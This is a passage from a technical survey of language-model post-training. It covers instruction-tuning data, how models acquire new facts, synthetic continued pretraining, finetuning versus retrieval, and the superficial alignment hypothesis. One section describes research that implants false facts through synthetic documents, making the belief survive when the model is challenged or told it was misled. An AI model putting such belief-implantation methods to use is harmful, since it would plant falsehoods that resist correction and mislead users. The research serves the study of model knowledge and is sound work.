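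To compare human answers with rewritten academic datasets as training data, Ouyang and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, these models did about as well as prefixed GPT-3. Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%, despite training on far more examples. The SFT model had an advantage because some of its training prompts, like the test prompts, came from OpenAI's customers, though not the same ones.

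InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its finetuning data was over 96% English and contained very little code. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples but didn't measure it. GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting. InstructGPT still had trouble with requests that combined several constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

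### Instructions written by models

Human demonstrations are expensive, and people asked to invent tasks tend to think of the same ones. To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write its own training data, starting from 175 tasks written by hand. In each round, they prompted GPT-3 with a list of eight instructions, six written by humans and two generated in earlier rounds. GPT-3 then added new instructions to the list, which made use of a base model's tendency to continue lists.

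GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it generated the label first and then a matching input, because when it wrote the input first, most inputs fell under one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. A filter removed instructions that mentioned images or were too similar to existing ones. The whole process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

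In a sample of 200 examples from the data, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct. Even so, finetuning GPT-3 on this data raised its ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained with SFT on human demonstrations but without reinforcement learning, scored 40.8.

Apart from the 175 seed tasks and the filter, everything in this data came from GPT-3. The model is unlikely to have learned many new facts or skills from its own flawed answers, so most of the gain must come from using existing abilities more reliably and ending its answers on time. The amount of data mattered less than one might expect. Ratings of the finetuned model on 252 practical requests nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions, and a few hundred were enough for the academic tasks.

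The finetuned model did 10% better when Wang and colleagues kept the instructions but had a later InstructGPT model write better outputs. This is distillation, since one model learns from a stronger model's answers. In 2023, the developers of Alpaca used the Self-Instruct method to generate requests and the same InstructGPT model to answer them, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes. Distilled data can contain knowledge and skills that the model being finetuned lacks, so a gain from it is weaker evidence of elicitation than a gain from Self-Instruct.

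### A present-day mixture

It has become harder to tell what SFT contributes to a finished model. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, an open model released by the Marin project in October 2026. Its ancestors include 14 post-trained models, linked by SFT, reinforcement learning, preference training and weight merging. Most of these models got worse on at least some benchmarks. Olmo 3 has a simpler training history, and Ettinger and colleagues published the data and the scores after each stage. The table shows the SFT prompts for the versions with 7 billion weights.

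| Type of prompt | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and requests with precise constraints | 449,000 | 446,000 |
| Mathematics and science | 957,000 | 374,000 |
| Code | 669,000 | 329,000 |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | none listed | 470,000 |
| Tool use | none listed | 228,000 |
| Safety | 90,000 | 110,000 |
| Many languages | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| FLAN | none listed | 90,000 |
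| Other | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 2.27 million | 2.15 million |

FLAN still makes up about 4% of the Instruct mixture. Many of the prompts appear more than once, with different answers. The largest mathematics set for Think uses each problem 16 times, so its 753,000 entries cover about 47,000 problems.

Other models wrote most of the answers. For Think, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote long solutions to math and coding problems, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning and replies for chat and safety prompts. For Instruct, the team removed the reasoning from some of this data and replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1.

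The team then filtered the data heavily. It ran generated code against tests and used software to check whether answers obeyed the stated constraints. It dropped answers with unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition, and those that named another company as the model's developer. It also removed prompts that overlapped with the benchmarks and prompts that asked for things a text model can't produce, such as pictures.

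The tool-use examples record a model calling functions and reading the results. In about 29,000 of them, OpenAI models used real tools to search scientific papers or the web. Another 200,000 are simulations in which a language model wrote everything, including the user's request and the tool's replies. The real examples more often involve several calls per request, but they cover only 11 functions, compared with 42,600 in the simulated ones.

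To choose the mixture for Instruct, the team ran small trials on the older OLMo 2. Each trial added up to 100,000 examples of one type to a base set of 100,000. Adding requests with precise constraints raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys such constraints, from 61.7 to 74.1. But the programming score fell from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding mathematics examples raised the mathematics score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered the IFEval score to 54.0. No single addition improved every test, so a developer who wants a general assistant has to balance the types of examples.

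### Scores after SFT alone

The next table shows scores for the 7-billion-weight models, from the base model to the final versions. Ettinger and colleagues tested the base model with a different set of benchmarks, so only two rows have a base-model score, and those scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones. Instruct's scores also reflect Think's SFT, which came before Instruct's own training.

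| Test | Base | Think after SFT | Think, final | Instruct after SFT | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.9 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 39.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 57.6 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 67.8 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| IFEval (constraints) | – | 77.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| IFBench (constraints) | – | 30.0 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
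| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | – | 43.9 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 40.9 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of Think's final mathematics score. Some of the rise from 39.8 to 94.4 must come from having room to write out the working, because the later test allows answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Instruct, which answers directly, scored 65.1 on the same test after SFT, and preference training and reinforcement learning then added 22 points. After SFT, Instruct scored almost the same as the base model on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge.

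Both models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval after SFT. The team had used IFEval during development and kept IFBench for the end, so the gap may mean the models learned to follow familiar kinds of constraints better than new ones. IFBench may also just be harder.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison that held the final SFT data and the tests fixed. They trained one development version of Instruct with Think's SFT first and one without it. The extra stage raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8, with gains of 5.6 points on MATH and 4.7 on expert science questions. The answers stayed short and didn't include the long reasoning. Training on reasoning therefore still helped after the model had stopped writing the reasoning out, which a change of format alone can't easily explain. However, the extra stage also added billions of training tokens, so the reasoning may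 not account for the whole gain.

Further SFT can lower a model's scores, even when the answers come from a stronger model. Ettinger and colleagues took a version of Think that averaged 70.3 after SFT and continued SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the same tests. Think's average fell to 64.5. They suspect that these answers were weaker than the ones Think had already trained on. When they instead used the same answers in preference training, pairing each with a worse answer from a much smaller Qwen model, the average rose to 72.9.

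## Which kind of training can put new facts into a model?

After SFT, Olmo 3 Instruct scored almost the same as its base model on MMLU, a test that depends heavily on knowledge. Either SFT is a poor way to teach facts, or the training examples contained few facts that the model lacked. To tell which, researchers need facts the model has never seen and more than one kind of test. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996." A model has stored the fact if it can complete that sentence. It can recall the fact if it can give the date in response to a differently worded question about her birthday. It can reason with the fact if it can tell whether she was born in an even month. Language models often pass one of these tests but fail the next.

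### Stored but not recalled

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program turned these details into a six-sentence biography. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies, finetuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The models could not have met the questions online. They also had to recall the answers instead of working them out, since no fact follows from the others, an advantage of such data that *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out. (The place of work is an exception, because it depends on the employer.)

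With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the start of a detail, they predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet after finetuning, they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. More varied biographies solved the problem, while a larger model, 1,350 passes over the biographies and many different finetuning settings did not.

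| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the details before it, but a question supplies only the person's name. When the model had trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, classifiers could read nearly all six details as soon as the person's name had appeared.

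Two further results suggest ways around the problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Giving some people several biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. A real base model's pretraining data describes many famous people in many wordings, so the model should already have some of this advantage.

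Reasoning with stored facts was even harder. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that could state everyone's birth month perfectly on 25,000 practice questions about whether the month was even. The models still failed unless they wrote the month down first. They did barely better than chance at comparing two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, even after 2.5 million practice questions. They could almost never name a person from the person's details, whatever the prompt, unless the training text had also put the details before the name. GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed some simple questions of these kinds in May 2024. Models that reason in writing before they answer should do better on the even-month questions, since they can state the month first. It is less clear that writing helps a model get from a date to a name.

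If practice with questions teaches a model how people will ask for facts, it might help to provide the practice before the facts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained models on question-answer pairs first and then on recent Wikipedia articles, which worked better than the usual reverse order. The effect has limits, however, as a model with 70 billion weights recalled only 62.7% of the facts, according to a later summary by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*.

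### When SFT examples contain unknown facts

In these experiments, the new facts came from documents, and finetuning taught the model to answer questions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) instead put the new facts into the SFT data in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and real questions, such as who founded Science of Mind. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions.

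Gekhman and colleagues then built SFT datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the finetuned models on other questions. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and it answered the test questions less accurately. A simple formula describes the relationship well:

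accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half.

The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on the full test set fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the base model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of facts that did not appear in the training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two earlier findings that may help explain this. When a finetuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers it learned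 for unknown facts. Newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues say their results support the view that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining and that finetuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently. Their evidence that finetuning on unknown facts does harm is strong, at least for long training on short answers, but their evidence on how it compares with pretraining is weaker because the experiment did not test pretraining. Each unknown fact also appeared as only one question in one wording, and the experiments with invented biographies show that plain text in one wording works badly too. A fair comparison would give both methods the same facts in the same variety of wordings.

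### Turning a few documents into many

A company's internal documents may state each fact only once or twice. Synthetic continued pretraining makes up for this by having a language model restate and connect the contents in many ways, then training on the result. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, introduced a version called EntiGraph, which works in four steps:

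1. A language model reads a document and lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in it.
2. The same model receives the document again with two or three of these entities and writes a passage about how they are related. It does this for many such combinations.
3. The developers collect the passages from all the documents into a new corpus.
4. They continue pretraining a base model on this corpus, with some general text as replay.

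Yang, Band and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens, nearly 6,000 times fewer than the biomedical papers that Gururangan and colleagues used. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand this text to 455 million tokens, then trained Llama 3 8B on the expanded text for two passes. They tested the model on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, first without retrieval and then with it.

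| Model | No documents at hand | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.22% | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | 51.30% | 86.09% (given the right document) |

Training on the original documents alone made Llama 3 8B slightly worse. Training on paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly than with EntiGraph. Training on the full EntiGraph corpus gave 80% of the improvement from retrieval, and combining the two did slightly better than retrieval alone. Retrieval found the right article for 99.63% of the questions, so the 60.35% score with retrieval mostly reflects how well a model of this size can use the text it is given. GPT-4 did far better when given the documents.

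The model also kept the new knowledge after instruction tuning, and could summarise an article given only its title and author. When prompts asked for more detail, it included more of the important points with only a few more errors, whereas a model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims.

EntiGraph adds no new information to the documents, so why does it help? Yang, Band and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are V entities, and the documents state each possible relation between two of them with probability p = λ/V. Each entity then has about λ stated relations, and a model trained on the documents knows only those. At each step, the text generator picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations connects them, it writes a passage that states the connection directly, and the trained model memorises it. After t steps, the share of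 relations the model knows is roughly

A(t) = p + C(1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here aₖ is the chance that a single step supplies a particular missing relation, and μₖ is the share of missing relations with that chance. Relations that lie on many chains tend to arrive early and others late, so A rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off. C is the share of pairs that a chain connects. For large V,

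C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

With two stated relations per entity (λ = 2), ρ is about 0.20 and C about 0.63. The generator cannot supply the remaining 37% of relations, however much text it produces, because they do not follow from the documents.

A fitted curve of this kind closely matches the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, although its adjustable constants make a good fit easier. In the mathematical model, the generator reads the document, reasons about it and writes down the conclusion, which the trained model then memorises. This arrangement suits a trained model that struggles to combine stored facts without writing anything down.

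The trained model may also have been learning from GPT-4. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by EntiGraph's first author, asks whether the improvement was "genuine learning, or merely distillation from a stronger teacher". GPT-4 answered 51.30% of the questions correctly without the documents, fewer than the trained Llama model, so its existing knowledge can't account for the whole result, though its ability to read and explain the documents might.

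### Simpler rewriting, and more of it

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the teacher more directly by having Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the documents it would learn from. Their method uses seven fixed prompts to generate key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

The documents were 200 passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. Without the passages, the base model answered 31.31% of 974 questions correctly. After training on about 3,200 rewrites of each passage, it answered 91.27%, almost the same as the 91.38% it scored with the passage in its prompt. The training used no stronger teacher model. In the same set-up, the model scored lower with fewer rewrites, 58.2% with five per passage and 70.74% with 27.

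Tang and colleagues also compared their prompts with other methods, using the same number of training tokens for nearly all of them. The second column shows Llama 3 8B's results on EntiGraph's questions about articles and short books.

| Training text | SQuAD passages | Articles and short books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.31% | 39.27% |
| Paraphrases | 86.86% | not run |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% | 52.33% |
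| SEAL | 74.23% | not run |
| EntiGraph | not run | 56.22% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% |
| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% |

SEAL trains the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding text that improves the trained model's answers. It did best when there was little text, but its output became repetitive and its lead disappeared as the amount grew. Active Reading has the generator write its own study strategies for each document. SPA's lead over EntiGraph is less than a point and could be due to chance. EntiGraph also had a better generator, since Tang and colleagues used a cheaper open model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of prompts seems to matter less than the variety and amount of text.

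Paraphrases did well in the SQuAD run, although Yang, Band and colleagues found that they scaled poorly. Yang, Band and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, about 29 times the length of the documents, while the SQuAD run reached about 4,000 times the length of its source text. The questions also differed. SQuAD answers are phrases taken from a short passage, so a paraphrase that keeps the phrase may be enough, whereas questions about a whole story often require the reader to connect distant parts of it.

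### Explanations or paraphrases?

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues studied another reason for the disagreement. They collected 36 computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's pretraining data. They had a language model rewrite each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of forum questions with answers. They call these rewrites auxiliary views because each explains the material from a different angle instead of only changing the words.

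In one test, they resumed the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B for 100 steps and added the documents to each batch of 1,024 sequences. Every version trained on the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents and inferences from them. The last column shows the log-probability that the model gave to the exact answer as the missing end of a sentence. Values closer to zero are better.

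| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Inferences | Exact wording of stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

Auxiliary views helped even with facts that the original documents state outright, although the model was trained on those documents less often. The ranking also depended on the form of the test. Training only on auxiliary views gave the best multiple-choice scores but did worse than training on the original documents on tests of exact wording. The gains were modest after a short training run, and the inference test had only 322 questions.

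The benefit of auxiliary views also depended on model size. They helped the model with 1 billion weights only a little, but they helped the one with 7 billion, and the benefit kept growing with size up to 32 billion. Experiments on small models could therefore miss it.

Batch size seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies of paraphrasing. With small batches, repeating the original text improved the model's inferences for about 20 exposures, after which it overfitted and its score fell sharply. Paraphrases prevented this, and the score kept rising for about 40 exposures. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting, so at a batch size of 256 the original text worked nearly as well as paraphrases. Lee and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found large benefits from paraphrasing with batches of 96, while a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues found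 that paraphrasing hurt factual learning with batches of 2,048.

They also compared eleven set-ups for generating the auxiliary views. Accuracy on stated facts was between 38.5% and 40.5% with all of them, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The best results came from gpt-oss-20B, the generator that had the least knowledge of the subjects. Qwen also did well when trained on its own rewrites. These two results make it unlikely that synthetic text works mainly by transferring a stronger model's knowledge. The generator still needs to understand the document, which could be a problem in very specialised fields.

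### Raw text, practice questions or retrieval

Developers who want a model to answer from new documents can train it on the text, train it on questions and answers, or use retrieval without changing the weights. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of finetuning with retrieval, and later researchers describe its results on paraphrasing differently. Yang, Band and colleagues call the gains it found from training on paraphrased Wikipedia articles inconsistent, while Lee and colleagues cite it as evidence that paraphrasing helps.

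*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) compared all three approaches on Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, after the tested models had finished pretraining. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is another name for retrieval.) GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote four-option questions about every short section of the articles. Each question required combining several facts, and guessing scores 25%.

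| Model | No new information | Training on the articles | Retrieval | SFT on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruct version | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The comparison favoured SFT, which may explain part of its apparently large lead. The models trained on DeepSeek's questions and were tested on GPT-4's questions about the same sections, so the training could have covered many of the tested facts. SFT also taught the models the task. In a second experiment, on school science, SFT raised Mistral's accuracy on physics questions from 35.4% to 80.6%, probably in good part because the model had practised choosing between options.

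The set-up also put training on raw text at a disadvantage, because the models saw the articles 20 times in their original wording and learned through small rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention layers, the placement that Thinking Machines found less effective. Training on raw text fell far short of retrieval. EntiGraph came much closer with 350 times as much text as the original documents, and SPA used 4,000 times as much to match the score of a model given the passage. Training can therefore replace looking things up, but SPA needed about 600,000 tokens of rewritten text for each SQuAD passage. Retrieval needs no rewriting, and an editor can correct a document without retraining the model.

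The results do not contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who tested their models on facts other than the ones they had trained on. SFT can teach a model the answers it is trained on and still make its other answers less reliable. Yang, Song and colleagues did not measure the effect on those other answers.

Models do not always learn the answers in their SFT data. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned the examples in ten SFT datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested models that had finished training on those examples. On average, the models consistently failed on 15.3% of the questions. Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to five causes, including contradictory examples, later examples overwriting what the model learned from earlier ones, and gaps in the base model's background knowledge.

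To add the missing knowledge, the researchers first extracted the facts behind the failed examples and checked which ones the base model could not produce in repeated attempts. They then gathered about 20 documents for each unfamiliar entity from Wikidata, Google Search and OpenAI's o1. They continued pretraining on a mixture of 20% these documents and 80% general text, then repeated the original SFT. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points. Extra passes of SFT on the original examples brought only marginal gains.

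This suggests that repeating an answer works less well than teaching the background to it. However, the continued pretraining used new documents chosen to cover what the model had missed, while the extra SFT reused the old examples. Running SFT on new questions written from those documents would show how much of the gain came from the training method rather than the new information.

### How firmly does a model hold an implanted fact?

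A model might repeat a new fact when asked about it directly but fail to use it anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 false claims, to check whether new training could displace what a model had already learned. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a new league in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

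For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents with next-token loss, using LoRA. Because the model otherwise tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations, they added 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a marker that did not count towards the loss. They compared this training with stating the claim in a persuasive prompt, and with editing the weights directly to change single facts.

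Models had to apply the claim as well as repeat it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the documents and the prompt led models to use false claims in such tasks, while direct editing mostly failed. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description.

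Only the beliefs learned from documents held up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models with the claim in their prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back. The implanted facts also resembled genuine knowledge in the models' internal states.

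Claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. So training had added the false law without fully replacing what the model had learned before.

Training a separate model for every new fact takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag that stated its fact. The goal was for the trained model to treat any new fact in the tag as something it had already learned. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the trained model still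 abandoned a new fact more easily than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

The models trained on a single false fact became much worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether various examples were real or fictional, including some they had made up, such as the Ondari River. The model trained on thousands of facts with tags kept most of this ability. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a set of expert science questions barely changed for any of the models, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the damage.

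## Does instruction tuning mainly bring out what is already there?

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a fact by inventing one that no model has seen. They can't easily do this with a skill such as arithmetic or summarising, because any large collection of text contains examples of it. If a base model fails a task when given one attempt per problem, researchers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has it but uses it only now and then.

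### Counting attempts

Letting the model try several times can tell them apart. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 64, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Suppose finetuning then raises the success rate on a single attempt from 5% to 80%. Users would notice the difference, but the base model would usually solve the problem within 64 attempts, so the gain may come from eliciting an ability it already had.

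Two models with the same average success rate of 5% can also differ in which problems they are able to solve. One might solve every problem 5% of the time, while another always solves the same one problem in twenty and never solves the rest. Both score 5% on pass@1, but on pass@64 the first scores about 96% and the second still scores 5%. If finetuning raised the second model's success rate to 80%, the gain could not be explained by correct answers that repeated sampling would already have found.

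Pass@k works only when answers are hard to guess, since 64 random guesses on a four-option question will almost certainly include the right one. The result also depends on k. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a pass@64 of about 6% and a pass@1000 of about 63%, so whether it "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts seem reasonable.

### What a model can reach

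*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines both terms relative to a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Without a limit, a language model can in a strict sense produce anything, because it gives almost any string of tokens a probability above zero. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within the budget its accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creation adds new ones to it.

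Their argument starts from the fact that much post-training keeps a model close to where it began. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y|x) the probability after training. Each answer has an "energy" E(x, y), which is low for answers that the training favours. Training looks for the q that minimises

average energy + β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

KL measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to q to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

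E + β(log(q/p₀) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for q gives

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) e^(−E(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. In reinforcement learning the energy is minus the reward, so training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the model initially gives the right answer 5% of the time, right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises them from 1:19 to 148:19 and the success rate to 89%. If the right answer had started at a probability of one in a million, the same training would raise it to only about 0.015%, and if it had started at zero, it would remain at zero.

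SFT fits the formula too, with E = −β log(p_demo/p₀), where p_demo is the distribution of the example answers. This choice of E makes q equal to p_demo, so the formula puts no limit on what SFT can teach as long as p₀ is above zero. The ratio becomes very large when the examples contain answers that the base model would practically never give, and Li and Liu treat this as the limit of elicitation. They therefore consider the source of the examples more important than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. Solutions from a stronger model or a long search may be well beyond what the base model can reach.

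They describe four regimes:

| Regime | Base model | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already produces the behaviour readily | Make it reliable |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to appear in many samples | Find the rare successes and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Rarely gets through the chain of unlikely steps that leads to it | Change how attempts arise, for example with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
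| Unsupported | Gives it no probability | Bring in new information or a different way of learning |

Li and Liu place many forms of instruction following, format control and style in the first regime. Their position paper contains no experiments and offers no standard way to measure accessible support. A larger sampling budget can also move a task up a row. The scheme still helps interpret other people's experiments, because it ties any claim of a new capability to evidence about what the base model could already do.

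### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known claim that instruction tuning mainly brings out what is already there. According to this hypothesis, training after pretraining adds almost no knowledge or ability and mainly teaches the model which of the many formats it already knows to use with people. If this is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for instruction tuning.

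Zhou and colleagues finetuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. The prompts were varied, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the finetuned model, LIMA, with five other models on 300 new prompts.

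| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The abstract reports that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. An early forum critique, *MetaAI*, subtitled "less is less for alignment", objected to counting ties together with wins and estimated that LIMA would win only 29% of comparisons with GPT-4 if judges had to choose. It also pointed out that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks. They had tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and found that it responded safely to 80% of them, but had not given the other models the same test. One reader replied that human judgements are often more informative than badly designed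 benchmarks, and that GPT-4 was far harder to beat than a model trained with similar resources.

The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Only Alpaca 65B started from the same base model as LIMA. The other comparisons mix differences in pretraining with differences in later training, so LIMA's losses to GPT-4 and wins over DaVinci003 aren't evidence for or against the hypothesis. The Alpaca result does show that crowd workers can prefer a model finetuned on 1,000 good examples to one finetuned on 52,000 weaker ones, but it doesn't show how well LLaMA 65B would have done with full modern post-training.

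Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data for a model with 7 billion weights and had ChatGPT rate its answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers in the training data for quality and style raised the rating by about half a point, while increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no difference. But careful selection by hand may not be essential. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) got better results than LIMA-style curation by taking the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets.

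A smaller experiment in the LIMA paper is more informative. The 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and in ten live conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent answers rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach a model to hold a conversation if it had learned nothing about how to do so in pretraining, although the test was also small, with only ten conversations.

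### Prompting instead of training

If tuning mainly selects a style, a good prompt might select it just as well. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first checked how often a base model and its tuned version favor different tokens. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. Most differences came early in an answer and involved words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Names, figures and other content words mostly matched.

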